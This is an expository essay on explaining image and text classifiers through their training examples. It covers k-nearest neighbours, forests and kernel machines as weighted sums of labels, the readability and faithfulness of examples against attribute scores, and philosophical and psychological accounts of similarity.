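# Explaining Image and Text Classifiers by Their Training Examples

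## Attributes, instances and two ways to explain a classifier

Example-based explanation explains the output of a machine-learning model by showing items from its training data. Researchers apply it mostly to classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph and "positive" or "negative" for a product review. Most other explanation methods instead score parts of the input, such as individual pixels or words. The argument for using examples is based largely on inputs like photographs, which people can recognise at a glance even though they can't interpret the brightness of a single pixel.

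### What a classifier learns from

A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of items whose correct classes are known. Each item (one photograph, one review, one patient record) is an instance, or example, and its class is its label. An attribute, often called a "feature" in the literature, is one variable in the description of an instance. In *Classic machine learning methods*, an introduction for readers with no background in the field, Faouzi and Colliot (2023) write the training set as a table with n rows, one for each instance, and p columns, one for each attribute. The n labels are in a separate column.

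How much a column means on its own depends on where it came from. The columns in a hospital's table might be age, systolic blood pressure and resting pulse. These are engineered attributes. A person chose and defined each one because it means something in medicine, so a doctor learns something from "blood pressure 165" without seeing the rest of the row.

MNIST is a standard test set of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each digit is a grid of 28 × 28 grey values, so its row in the table has 784 columns. Each instance is raw input, as the scanner or camera recorded it, without engineered attributes. Column 400 holds the brightness of the eighth spot in the fifteenth row of the grid, which can be part of the stroke of a 7 in one image and blank paper in the next.

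### Numbers on columns, weights on rows

An explanation can attach its numbers to the columns of this table or to the rows.

An attribute-based explanation, also called feature attribution, gives each attribute of the input a number that shows how much it counted toward the prediction. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) describes a form in which these numbers add up to the prediction. For an invented patient with a predicted risk of 0.45, blood pressure might contribute 0.30, age 0.20 and pulse −0.05. LIME and SHAP produce scores of this general kind. For an MNIST digit, the explanation has 784 numbers, one for each pixel.

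An example-based explanation shows training instances connected with the prediction. In its most exact form, which Dong and colleagues call example attribution, every training instance gets a weight, and the weights and labels together reproduce the prediction:

f(x) = Σ w_i(x) y_i

Here x is the new input, y_i is the label of training instance i, and w_i(x) is the weight of that instance for x. The sum runs over the whole training set. A training photograph's label is fixed, but its weight depends on x, so the weight can be large for one input and zero for another.

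To add up labels such as "cat", we first have to turn them into numbers. With two classes, we can write 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and f(x) is then the score for "cat". For more classes, *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (Boström, 2023) codes each label as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the correct class. The sum then gives one score per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

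The formula does not limit the length of the explanation. With a training set of 60,000 digits, the explanation has 60,000 terms, far more than the 784 pixel scores, and a person can look through it only if nearly all the weights are zero. Other example-based explanations don't use such weights. Some show prototypes, which are instances, or parts of instances, that represent many others.

### k-nearest neighbours

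An instance-based classifier computes its prediction from the labels of stored instances, weighted by their similarity to the input. Mooney, in *Instance Based Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, contrasts this with algorithms that construct an explicit generalisation from the data. Training an instance-based classifier can amount to memorising the training set, and most of the computing then happens at prediction time. The standard case is k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which handles a new input x as follows:

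1. Compute the distance between x and every training instance.
2. Keep the k instances with the smallest distances. These are the neighbours.
3. Give each neighbour a weight of 1/k, and every other training instance a weight of 0.
4. Add up the weights separately for each class.
5. Output the class with the largest total.

The designer chooses k and the distance. An odd k prevents ties between two classes, and a k above 1 makes the result less sensitive to a single mislabelled instance. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two instances' attributes. For two MNIST digits, the sum covers 784 differences.

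How close two instances are depends on how they are represented as well as on the distance formula, because the same formula gives different neighbours for different representations of the same pictures. Here, "similarity measure" means both the rule for how close two instances are and the representation the rule is applied to. The representation can be the raw pixels or an embedding, which is the list of numbers that a neural network (a model that passes its input through successive layers of arithmetic) uses to represent an instance at one of its layers.

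Suppose that k = 5, and that three of a new photograph's five neighbours are labelled "cat" and two are labelled "dog". Each neighbour has a weight of 1/5, so the score for "cat" is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, the score for "dog" is 0.4, and the classifier outputs "cat". The explanation is the five pictures with their labels, because no other training picture enters the sum.

Equal weights are a choice too. Faouzi and Colliot give, as the other common option, weights inversely proportional to distance, so that closer neighbours count for more. With invented distances for the five pictures, the two schemes come out like this:

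| Neighbour's label | Distance | Equal weight | Inverse-distance weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| dog | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cat | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cat | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| cat | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With inverse-distance weights, "cat" scores 0.4 and "dog" 0.6, so the answer changes to "dog" even though the five pictures are the same. When the weights are unequal, the explanation should therefore include them along with the pictures. Mooney also mentions a variant in which every training instance votes, with a weight that falls with the square of its distance. The formula covers this variant too, but a full explanation would be the entire training set.

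An instance's weight is also different from its influence, which is how much a prediction would change if someone removed or reweighted that instance in the training set. Measuring influence needs its own methods, because a weight doesn't show what would happen without the instance. In the equal-weights case, deleting one of the two dogs from the training set brings the sixth-nearest picture into the vote. If that picture is a cat, the score for "cat" rises to 0.8; if it is a dog, the score stays at 0.6.

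### Forests and kernel machines as weighted sums

Several classifiers that seem unrelated to k-NN also compute a weighted sum of training labels. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on attributes (such as "is pixel 400 brighter than 0.5?") that sends each instance to one of many end points, called leaves. It scores a new input by averaging the labels of the training instances in the same leaf. If that leaf holds four training instances, each has a weight of 1/4 and all others have a weight of 0.

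A random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a different random resample of the training set, so the weight of a training instance in the forest is the average of its weights in the trees. An instance gets a large weight if it often shares a small leaf with the input. Boström uses these weights to explain forest predictions without approximating the model. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) note in *Why do Random Forests Work?* that the trees have to average the labels in a leaf. If each tree instead casts a single vote for its majority class, the weighted sum of training labels no longer exactly equals the forest's prediction.

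An exact explanation can still be long. Boström trained forests of 500 trees on MNIST and found that an average of 5,846.9 training images had a non-zero weight in each prediction. He then changed the prediction procedure to use only the top-weighted images, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. Ten images were enough to match the ordinary forest, with an accuracy of 97.4% against 97.2%. One of his illustrations shows the five training digits that led the modified forest to misclassify a 7 as a 2 with a score of 0.75.

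Kernel classifiers reach the weighted sum by another road. A kernel K is a function that takes two instances and returns a number, which for the common choices grows as the instances become more alike. The best-known kernel classifier is the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the boundary with the widest possible margin. With labels coded as +1 and −1, scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, a page of documentation for a popular Python library, gives its decision function as

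f(x) = Σ α_i K(x_i, x) y_i + b

and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The weight of training instance i is thus α_i K(x_i, x), the product of a coefficient fixed in training and a similarity to the input. The coefficient is zero for every instance outside the margin on its own side, which leaves a subset of the training set, the support vectors, to do all the work.

This method differs from k-NN in that it includes a constant b that belongs to no training instance, and its weights need not add up to 1, so the result is a score rather than a share of a vote. Other methods also produce sums of this form. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola present the representer theorem in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, which shows that the solutions to a large class of learning problems are sums of kernels centred on the training points.

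In k-NN with a fixed distance and a fixed k, the weights depend only on the inputs, so relabeling one of the two dogs in the worked case as a cat raises the score for "cat" from 0.6 to exactly 0.8. In a tree, as Curth and colleagues point out, the training labels also help decide where the tests fall. Relabeling an instance and training again may therefore change the leaves, and with them all the weights. The weights of a forest describe the forest as it stands, but they don't show how each instance shaped it.

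k-NN can be explained by examples because its weights follow similarity and almost all of them are zero. Predicting with a weighted sum of the training labels is not enough to make a classifier instance-based. Curth and colleagues count even linear regression among the methods that predict this way, and nobody would explain a regression line by listing every point behind it. Allerbo and Schön (2025), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, show that neural networks can be written this way too, up to an error that shrinks with the step size used in training.

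### Deciding by examples and explaining by examples

An ordinary neural network classifier keeps no training pictures. It turns the input into a class through its layers, and deleting the training set after training would not change its outputs. Someone can still search the training set for pictures that resemble the input and present them as the explanation. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), uses the standard terms "post-hoc" for methods that are applied to a model after training and "explainable by design" for models that are built so that their workings can serve as the explanation.

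The two explanations can look identical on screen, with five pictures of cats and dogs beside a new photograph. Swapping the labels of the five stored pictures, without retraining, shows the difference. The k-NN classifier's answer changes because it adds up those labels, while the network's answer stays the same because it doesn't use the stored pictures to classify the new photograph.

The method of Dong and colleagues can give either a built-in or an after-the-fact explanation. It runs k-NN on embeddings from a trained network. If people act on the k-NN vote, the neighbours are a built-in explanation of it. If people act on the network's own output and the neighbours only accompany it, the explanation is after-the-fact, and the vote and the network may disagree on some inputs.

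An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warn against conflating them. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Two further questions are whether people can read an explanation and whether it helps them make better decisions.

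*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) grants that after-the-fact explanations can be faithful in principle, but warns of a particular risk of rationalisation, meaning a story that sounds right but leaves out what drove the prediction. Examples can also be an incomplete explanation when the model predicts by weighted sums. In Boström's ordinary MNIST forest, the ten top-weighted images together carry only 4.8% of the weight, so they show a small part of what determined the prediction. His modified procedure predicts from those ten images alone.

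Anyone can check whether an explanation of a k-NN classifier is faithful by redoing the addition, but no such check exists for neural networks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can directly observe a language model's decision process, so researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

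## Why whole examples can be read when single attributes cannot

k-NN has a reputation for being easy to interpret. *Run like a Neural Network, Explain like K-Nearest Neighbor* gives the usual reason, which is that k-NN relies on similar cases. That reason is incomplete, because similar cases only help a person who can make sense of them. For inputs such as photographs, the full argument has four premises:

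1. An explanation works only if its parts mean something to the person who reads it.
2. A single pixel of a photograph, or a single sample of a sound recording, means nothing to that person.
3. People can take in a whole picture or a short text.
4. In an instance-based classifier with a given similarity measure, particular training instances and their labels fix the prediction.

Naming those instances therefore explains the prediction in parts that the reader understands.

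The conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4. Premise 2 rules out the main alternative, an explanation that scores each pixel. If premise 2 were false, examples would still be readable, but pixel scores would be readable too.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, points out that the attributes a model uses may be hard to understand, so an explanation may need different ones. It adds that nobody can be expected to follow a prediction when hundreds or thousands of attributes contribute to it, even if they can inspect every weight. The parts of an explanation therefore have to be few as well as meaningful. Which parts are meaningful also depends on the reader, which matters for the hard cases below.

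Premise 4 is true of k-NN by construction, since anyone can redo the vote. But it takes the similarity measure as given. Microsoft's design guidance on example-based explanations lists similarity criteria that mean nothing to users as a common pitfall. Most of the disagreement is about premises 2 and 3.

### Three questions to ask of an attribute

"Means something" is vague, but we can replace it with three questions:

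- Does the attribute mean the same thing in every instance? If it doesn't, what a reader learns from one explanation won't carry over to the next.
- Can it change alone, so that the result is still a plausible instance? If it can't, "what if this value were different?" has no sensible answer.
- Does the reader know what it stands for? If not, a score for it tells them nothing.

Here is how five attributes do:

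| Attribute | Same meaning everywhere? | Can change alone? | Does the reader know what it stands for? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systolic blood pressure | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if the reader is a doctor |
| One pixel | No | Only as a speck | Only its position and brightness |
| The word "excellent" | Mostly | Often | Yes |
| A patch of an image | No | Only by leaving a hole | Sometimes |
| One embedding coordinate | Often not | Rarely | No |

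A blood pressure of 165 is high for any adult. A 60-year-old with a pulse of 70 could have a pressure of 165 or 125, and neither would surprise a doctor. Blood pressure and pulse are not fully independent, because a drug that lowers one may also change the other, but it still makes sense to ask what would happen if the pressure were 125 instead of 165.

In a table of MNIST digits, column 400 holds the brightness of one pixel, which by itself tells a reader little about the digit. If we move a handwritten 7 one pixel to the right, column 400 takes the value that column 399 had. Hundreds of values may change, but the picture still shows the same 7. If we change only column 400, we get a speck that most people would ignore. Similarly, in a sound recording with 16,000 samples per second, a delay of one thousandth of a second moves every value along by 16 columns, but a listener hears the same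 word.

Premise 2 has exceptions. If a camera is fixed above a car park, one pixel may always show the same parking space, so its brightness means roughly the same thing in every picture. The premise applies to pictures in which objects can appear anywhere in the frame.

A more general objection is that people view pixel scores together, usually as a heat map in which each pixel is coloured by its score. A heat map can be readable even when its individual scores are not, but viewers read it by grouping pixels into regions, such as an ear or a stroke of a digit, so the meaningful unit is the region. Even then, the map shows where the important pixels are but not what mattered about them. A bright area over a cat's ear could reflect the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of the fur.

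A word is more like a blood pressure reading than a pixel, because it usually means something on its own. In a review, "excellent" is usually praise, although "not excellent" and a sarcastic "Excellent, another dead battery" are exceptions. Readers of the review know the word, and we can often replace it with "terrible" and still have a normal sentence. An attribute-based explanation of a text classifier therefore starts with parts that people already understand, which is consistent with some users' preference for highlighted words over example texts.

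Ribeiro and colleagues give a case in which a reader probably learns more from the words a classifier relies on than from examples. They trained a support vector machine to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts outside the training set. Using LIME, they found that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone who saw five similar atheism posts instead might easily have assumed that they were similar because of their subject matter.

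Only some patches of an image can be read on their own. A patch that shows a dog's ear is recognisable, but a patch of plain fur may not be. If the patch is a fixed square, such as the top left corner, it may contain sky in one photograph and a face in another. If software cuts the patch to fit the picture, the next photograph has no corresponding patch. Greying out a patch also leaves a hole that real photographs don't have.

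An embedding coordinate has a fixed position in the network and is always calculated the same way, but it need not have a single meaning. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe polysemanticity, in which one unit of a network takes high values in several unrelated contexts. We can also change one coordinate arithmetically and leave the others fixed, but possibly no photograph would produce exactly that change.

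### Recovering readable attributes

The main objection to premise 2 is that an explanation doesn't have to use the attributes that the model uses. LIME was an early and influential way of doing without them. For an image, it works like this:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
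3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the class in question.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are present. Copies closer to the original count for more, and only a limited number of patches may have a non-zero weight.
5. Show the patches with the largest weights.

For text, LIME switches words on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues call these switches an interpretable representation, which can be completely different from the features the classifier uses. For example, a classifier may use embeddings that nobody can read, and LIME will still explain its predictions in terms of the words in the text.

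The representation also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The brown tint covers the whole picture, so no list of patches can express it. If the classifier were instance-based, a reader could fairly easily guess the reason from a row of sepia photographs labelled "retro".

Concept bottleneck models build readable attributes into the classifier. The model first scores the image on a list of named concepts, such as "red bill" for a photograph of a bird, and then predicts the class from those scores. The original version needed people to annotate the training images with the concepts, but many later versions generate the list automatically.

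An explanation can list readable names and still not fit the picture. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) asked people, mostly students, to compare explanations from three of these models. The annotators saw an image, its correct class and two predictions, each with up to five of the concepts that had contributed most to it. They could prefer one explanation or call the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 900 pairs. Counting both kinds of tie as one answer, all three agreed on only 31.4% of the pairs, and no two agreed on 12.1%. The annotators could presumably read the concept names, so they probably disagreed about whether the concepts were visible in the image or relevant to the class.

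Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for readable attributes in an existing network. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Researchers hope that each number in the longer list, called a feature, will stand for one thing. In one set-up that Chiaburu and colleagues used, the autoencoder turned the 384 numbers describing a patch of a bird photograph into 12,288, of which about 100 were non-zero.

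These features come without names. To test whether people could name them, Chiaburu and colleagues showed participants five photographs for each of two features, chosen for their high values on that feature. Marks on each photograph showed where the value was low, medium or high. Most participants worked out that one feature stood for branches and the other for water. They then had a harder task, predicting the values on ten new photographs per feature. The average correlation between their predictions and the true values was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water.

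This is encouraging, but the test was small and probably made the features look easier to read than they are. Both features were among those with the highest values. The researchers also dropped 5 of the 21 participants, leaving 16, because their descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. The people dropped may have been those who found the features hardest to read. Chiaburu and colleagues also compared several standard measures of how interpretable such features are, and most did not agree with one another as expected.

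The participants learned what each feature stood for by looking at whole photographs, so this method of making attributes readable depends on premise 3. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of images may not establish that a feature influences what the model does. To find out, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

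Premise 2 holds if it is narrowed to say that a single attribute of a raw image or recording means nothing by itself. An attribute-based explanation of an image can still be readable if someone constructs better attributes. But each method of constructing them adds a step that can go wrong. A division into patches can miss the tint, a concept score may not match its name, and someone may guess wrong about a feature. Showing a stored training picture needs no such step. The premise was never very strong for text, since words are already readable.

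### When people can take in a whole instance

Premise 3 is true of many photographs, but not of instances in general. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) cites Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* for the point that k-NN explains itself only if people can understand the individual instances. This requires a way to present an instance that makes sense to a person. A photograph meets this condition because we can display it. A table row with three columns also meets it, since "age 61, blood pressure 165, pulse 80" describes a patient.

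There is some support for premise 3 in psychology. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people classify a new item by comparing it with individual items they remember. The main rival theory was that people compare it with an average, or prototype, of each category. Robert Nosofsky later generalised Medin and Schaffer's model. Leaving out a term for a person's bias towards one answer, his version gives the probability that someone puts item x in category A as

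P(A | x) = Σ_{j in A} s(x, j) / Σ_{all j} s(x, j)

where s(x, j) is the similarity between x and the remembered item j, which falls off exponentially with the distance between them. If we label the members of A with 1 and everything else with 0, this is another weighted sum of labels. The weight of each remembered item is its share of the total similarity.

Premise 3 requires only that a person who looks at a picture of a cat can see what it shows, so it would hold even if prototype theory explained categorisation better than exemplar theory. If exemplar theory is right, an instance-based classifier decides roughly as people do, and its explanations should feel natural. But the theory is about how people reach a judgement, and they may do so without being able to say which remembered items they used. Much of the early evidence for it also came from simple artificial stimuli that varied in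 only a few respects.

People also care about which examples appear together. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, asked 24 adults to choose pictures that would teach someone to recognise a species of invented alien. The pictures of each species varied smoothly between two extremes. People who could choose only one picked the midpoint most often, in 26.4% of trials. When they could choose two or three, they chose pictures that were more spread out than chance would predict. k-NN instead returns the closest examples, which could be five nearly identical pictures. A reader would understand each one but learn little about where the class ends.

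Three kinds of instance put more pressure on the premise.

The first is a chest X-ray shown to a layperson. They can see ribs and lungs, and they can read the label "pneumonia" on its five neighbours, but they can't see the signs of pneumonia. They therefore can't judge whether the neighbours resemble the new X-ray in a way that matters. A radiologist often can, so the same five images may satisfy premise 3 for the radiologist but not for the layperson.

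A forty-page contract has the opposite problem. Its reader may understand every sentence, but five neighbours come to 200 pages. Dividing the contracts into clauses and classifying each clause separately makes the neighbours short enough to read, but it changes the classifier as well as the explanation. If the classifier still compares whole contracts and the reader sees only excerpts, somebody has to choose the excerpts, and the similarity may have come from the pages left out.

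The original argument reverses when each example is a table row with 300 columns. Every column may be an engineered attribute that passes all three questions, but five neighbours contain 1,500 values, too many to take in at a glance. Karolczak (2025) notes that training instances often have numerous attributes, only some of which contribute meaningfully to the model's behaviour or to the similarity. Showing only those attributes would make the rows readable, but choosing them already requires an attribute-based explanation of which ones mattered.

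The number of attributes is therefore a poor guide to whether people can read an instance. Chiaburu and colleagues resized their photographs to 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so each photograph consists of 150,528 numbers. Most people could say within a second or so that such a photograph showed a bird on a branch, but would need much longer to read the 300 numbers in the table.

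### The case for explaining k-NN by attributes

Barceló and colleagues think that showing the neighbours, which they call the "data perspective", is often the wrong way to explain k-NN. They argue that when each instance has hundreds or thousands of attributes, the neighbours may be too complex for a person to interpret, and showing them doesn't reveal which attributes were important. They propose a "feature perspective", which explains a prediction by the values of the input's attributes.

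Barceló and colleagues give an example using MNIST digits in which every pixel is either black or white. A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1, trained only on 4s and 9s, correctly labels a test image as a 4 because its nearest neighbour is a 4. The smallest change that would make the nearest neighbour a 9 involves 13 of the 784 pixels, so changing any 12 would not alter the label. The researchers present those 13 pixels, which mark key differences between the shapes of the two digits, as the explanation of why the image was not labelled a 9.

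The altered image is a counterfactual explanation, an input close to the original that the classifier assigns to a different class. Barceló and colleagues also study sufficient reasons, which are sets of attributes whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other attributes take.

One of their examples has three attributes that can each be 0 or 1, and the training set contains all eight combinations. Three of them, (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), are positive, and the rest are negative. With k = 1, the input (0,0,0) is negative. Fixing the third attribute at 0 guarantees that answer, because every combination ending in 0 is negative. Fixing the first two at 0 also guarantees it, but fixing only one of them does not. Both sets are minimal, since we can't remove an attribute from either without losing the guarantee, but only the third attribute by itself is the minimum, the smallest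 possible set.

These explanations are harder to compute for some distances than for others. The table gives the main results for two classes and odd k. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means NP-hard or coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Task | Euclidean distance | Sum of absolute differences, or number of differing pixels |
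| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance | Efficient for fixed k | Hard |
| Check whether a set of attributes is a sufficient reason | Efficient for fixed k | Efficient for k = 1, hard for k of 3 or more |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Hard |

Euclidean distance is easier because the inputs closer to one training instance than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that get a particular class therefore fill regions with flat sides, and standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point in each region. The number of regions rises steeply with k, so this is practical only when k is small. The method does not work with the sum of absolute differences, because the boundaries are not flat in this way.

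"Hard" describes how computing time grows in the worst cases, so particular problems can still be manageable. In experiments with k = 1 on a laptop, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for data with hundreds of attributes and up to a thousand training instances. The hard problems took under two minutes. By comparison, finding the neighbours takes almost no extra computation, because k-NN has to find them anyway to predict.

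They object to the data perspective because an example has too many attributes to read and doesn't show which ones mattered. Both objections are right for a 300-column table. For a digit, only the second holds, because people can see a 4 without going through 784 values. Someone who sees the test image next to its nearest neighbour can tell that both are 4s, but needs the 13 pixels to see which parts of the strokes kept the classifier from answering "9".

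But the 13 pixels are readable only because they appear on top of the digit. Listed as column numbers and values, they would fail the three questions just as column 400 did. On the digit, the viewer sees them together as a missing or extra piece of a stroke, which takes the same ability to read a whole picture that premise 3 relies on. For images, then, the example is better evidence for showing marked differences along with the neighbours than for showing them instead of the neighbours.

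The approach also depends on what k-NN receives as input. In the MNIST example the attributes are pixels, so a person can see a change in them. If k-NN runs on embeddings from a neural network, the mathematical results still apply and the same algorithms find the smallest change in the embedding. But a reader cannot interpret "13 coordinates would have to change" unless somebody first turns the altered embedding back into a picture. The neighbours are still easy to display, because each embedding belongs to a training photograph.

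### A readable explanation can still be wrong

The argument concludes that people can read an explanation made of examples. Whether the explanation is faithful depends only on premise 4, which does not hold for an ordinary neural network. People could still read the same photographs, or five cat photographs picked at random, just as easily beside that network's answer.

The argument also doesn't show that examples are useful. A doctor could understand all five neighbours of an X-ray, know that they determined the classifier's answer, and still be no better at noticing when that answer is wrong. Five convincing neighbours might even make the doctor more likely to accept a wrong answer. Researchers have to compare people's decisions with and without the examples to find out whether that happens.

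## What counts as similar

A list of neighbours shows which training instances decided a k-NN prediction, but not how they resemble the input or why these five were closer than thousands of others. Both depend on the similarity measure, which was taken as given in premise 4.

The similarity measure is calculated from attributes or embedding coordinates, so the explanation still depends on the unreadable variables that examples were supposed to replace. Anyone can redo the vote from five labels, but they would have to recalculate the distances to find out why a sixth picture was left out of the vote.

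Fedele, Cascione and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Interpretable Instance-Based Learning through Pairwise Distance Trees* that a person can fully interpret k-NN only if the distance function is transparent and compares instances on a limited number of attributes. This condition may be too strict for photographs. If people can see that two pictures are alike, they lose little by not seeing how the distance was calculated, unless it measured something other than the likeness they see.

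### A stroke, a moved stroke and a 7

Here are three shapes on a 5 × 5 grid of black and white pixels:

```
  input        moved        two pixels
  stroke       stroke       added

. . # . .    . . . # .    # # # . .
. . # . .    . . . # .    . . # . .
. . # . .    . . . # .    . . # . .
. . # . .    . . . # .    . . # . .
. . # . .    . . . # .    . . # . .
```

Most people would read the first two images as a 1 and the last as a 7. But moving the stroke one column turns five black pixels white and five white pixels black, so the shifted 1 differs from the input in 10 pixels, while the 7 differs in only 2. The Euclidean distances are the square roots of these counts, about 3.16 and 1.41, so the 7 is closer to the input.

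If the training set contains only the moved stroke and the 7, a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 labels the input "7". The explanation, a picture of a 7, is readable and faithful. The reader can see from it that something went wrong, but not what went wrong.

We could instead slide one shape sideways to where it best fits the other, then count the pixels that still differ. The table compares the two measures and adds two more shapes.

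| Compared with the input stroke | Differing pixels | Differing pixels after sliding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stroke moved one column | 10 | 0 |
| Stroke moved two columns | 10 | 0 |
| Two pixels added at the top | 2 | 2 |
| Blank grid | 5 | 5 |

By plain pixel count, a blank grid is more similar to the stroke than the same stroke one column over, and moving the stroke two columns gives the same result as moving it one. The sliding measure fixes both problems for digits. On a scanned form, though, a stroke in one column might mean "yes" and a stroke in the next column "no". The sliding measure would treat these opposite answers as identical, so the plain count would be better. Someone therefore has to decide whether position matters before choosing a measure.

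Pixel distance works better on MNIST than this example suggests, because MNIST digits are roughly centred and the 60,000 training images usually include a 1 in nearly the same position as the 1 being classified.

### Goodman's argument

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) argued that calling two things similar tells us very little until we say in what respect. One of his examples is close to the stroke and the 7. A printed "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A", so similar shapes can't be what makes two marks the same letter. He can say only that all a's are alike in being a's, which adds nothing to saying that they are a's.

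Goodman argues more generally that the obvious definitions of similarity fail. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, and if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties doesn't help either, because Goodman shows that every pair gets the same count. He treats a property as a class of things, and any collection can be a class. In a world of four pictures, a class that contains pictures 1 and 2 can include or leave out each of the other two, so four classes contain both 1 and 2. The same is true of any other pair. With n things, each pair shares 2^(n−2) properties.

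The importance of a property depends on who is comparing and why, so counting only important properties, or weighting them by importance, does not give one fixed measure of similarity. At an airport check-in desk, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination and owner. Saying how two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" redundant, since "These bags are similar in that both are red" means that both are red. Goodman concludes that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled".

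An explanation by training example claims that a classifier gave an input its label because the input resembles a certain training instance. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, describes the underlying inference that if A belongs to the positive class and B is similar to A, then B is likely to be positive too. Unless we specify in what respect A and B are similar, this inference would support any label, because B resembles members of every class in some respect.

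In k-NN, two examples are similar when the distance between their lists of numbers is small, which anyone with the data can check. This specifies how they are similar, so the explanation has content, though Goodman's argument might suggest otherwise. But the reader sees the two pictures and not the calculation, and assumes they are similar in some other way, such as "both have floppy ears". The reader then knows which training examples determined the prediction but may be wrong about why they were close to the input.

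Once we know in what respect a neighbour resembles the input, calling the two "similar" adds nothing, as Goodman argued. The neighbour itself still matters because its label counts in the vote. A complete explanation of a k-NN prediction therefore needs both the neighbours that determined it and the respect in which they resemble the input.

Another of Goodman's examples shows that things can be similar in pairs without all sharing a feature. One disc is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and the last half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Similarly, a photograph and its five neighbours may have no feature common to all six, even if each neighbour is close to the photograph for a good reason. Someone who sees the six pictures together will probably still look for one.

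### A reply from psychology

Some psychologists accepted that similarity depends on context and built the dependence into their theories. In 1977 Amos Tversky proposed to describe each object by a set of attributes and to measure the similarity of a to b as

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A \ B) − β f(B \ A)

Here A and B are the attribute sets of the two objects. The function f gives the weight, or salience, of a set of attributes, and θ, α and β are nonnegative constants. Shared attributes raise the similarity, and attributes found in only one object reduce it.

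The formula can describe both ways of comparing the strokes. Suppose the input has the attributes "vertical stroke" and "in column 3". The moved stroke has "vertical stroke" and "in column 4", and the 7 has both of the input's attributes plus "bar at the top". If the three constants and the weight of each attribute are all 1, the moved stroke scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and the 7 scores 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, so the 7 is more similar. If we give position a weight of 0, as we would for digits, the moved stroke scores 1 and the 7 scores 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the moved stroke is more similar.

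Tversky's formula also allows *a* to be more similar to *b* than *b* is to *a*, if α and β differ. People in his experiments judged this way, typically rating North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so it can't reproduce this asymmetry.

I think this is a good reply to the charge that similarity is too ill-defined to be useful. Once the attributes and weights are fixed, "more similar" has an exact meaning, and the weights determine which respects count. But the theory starts from a list of attributes, and somebody had to decide that "bar at the top" belonged on it. Such a list exists for a table of patients but not for a photograph given as pixels, and the argument for examples began with that problem.

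In 1993, Douglas Medin and colleagues argued that people often decide which respects matter while comparing things, rather than beforehand. A k-NN classifier with a fixed distance compares every pair in the same way. If Medin and colleagues are right, a reader who looks through five neighbours may see a different similarity in each, and the distance may have measured none of them.

### When the nearest is hardly nearer

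A similarity measure can also fail by making nearly everything equally similar. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general result about this. Let d be the distance between a random input and a random training instance, each described by m attributes, and keep the number of training instances fixed. If, for some fixed p > 0,

Var(d^p) / (E[d^p])² → 0 as m grows,

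then for every ε > 0 the probability that

d_max ≤ (1 + ε) d_min

approaches 1. In other words, if the spread of the distances shrinks relative to their size, the farthest training instance ends up barely farther away than the nearest.

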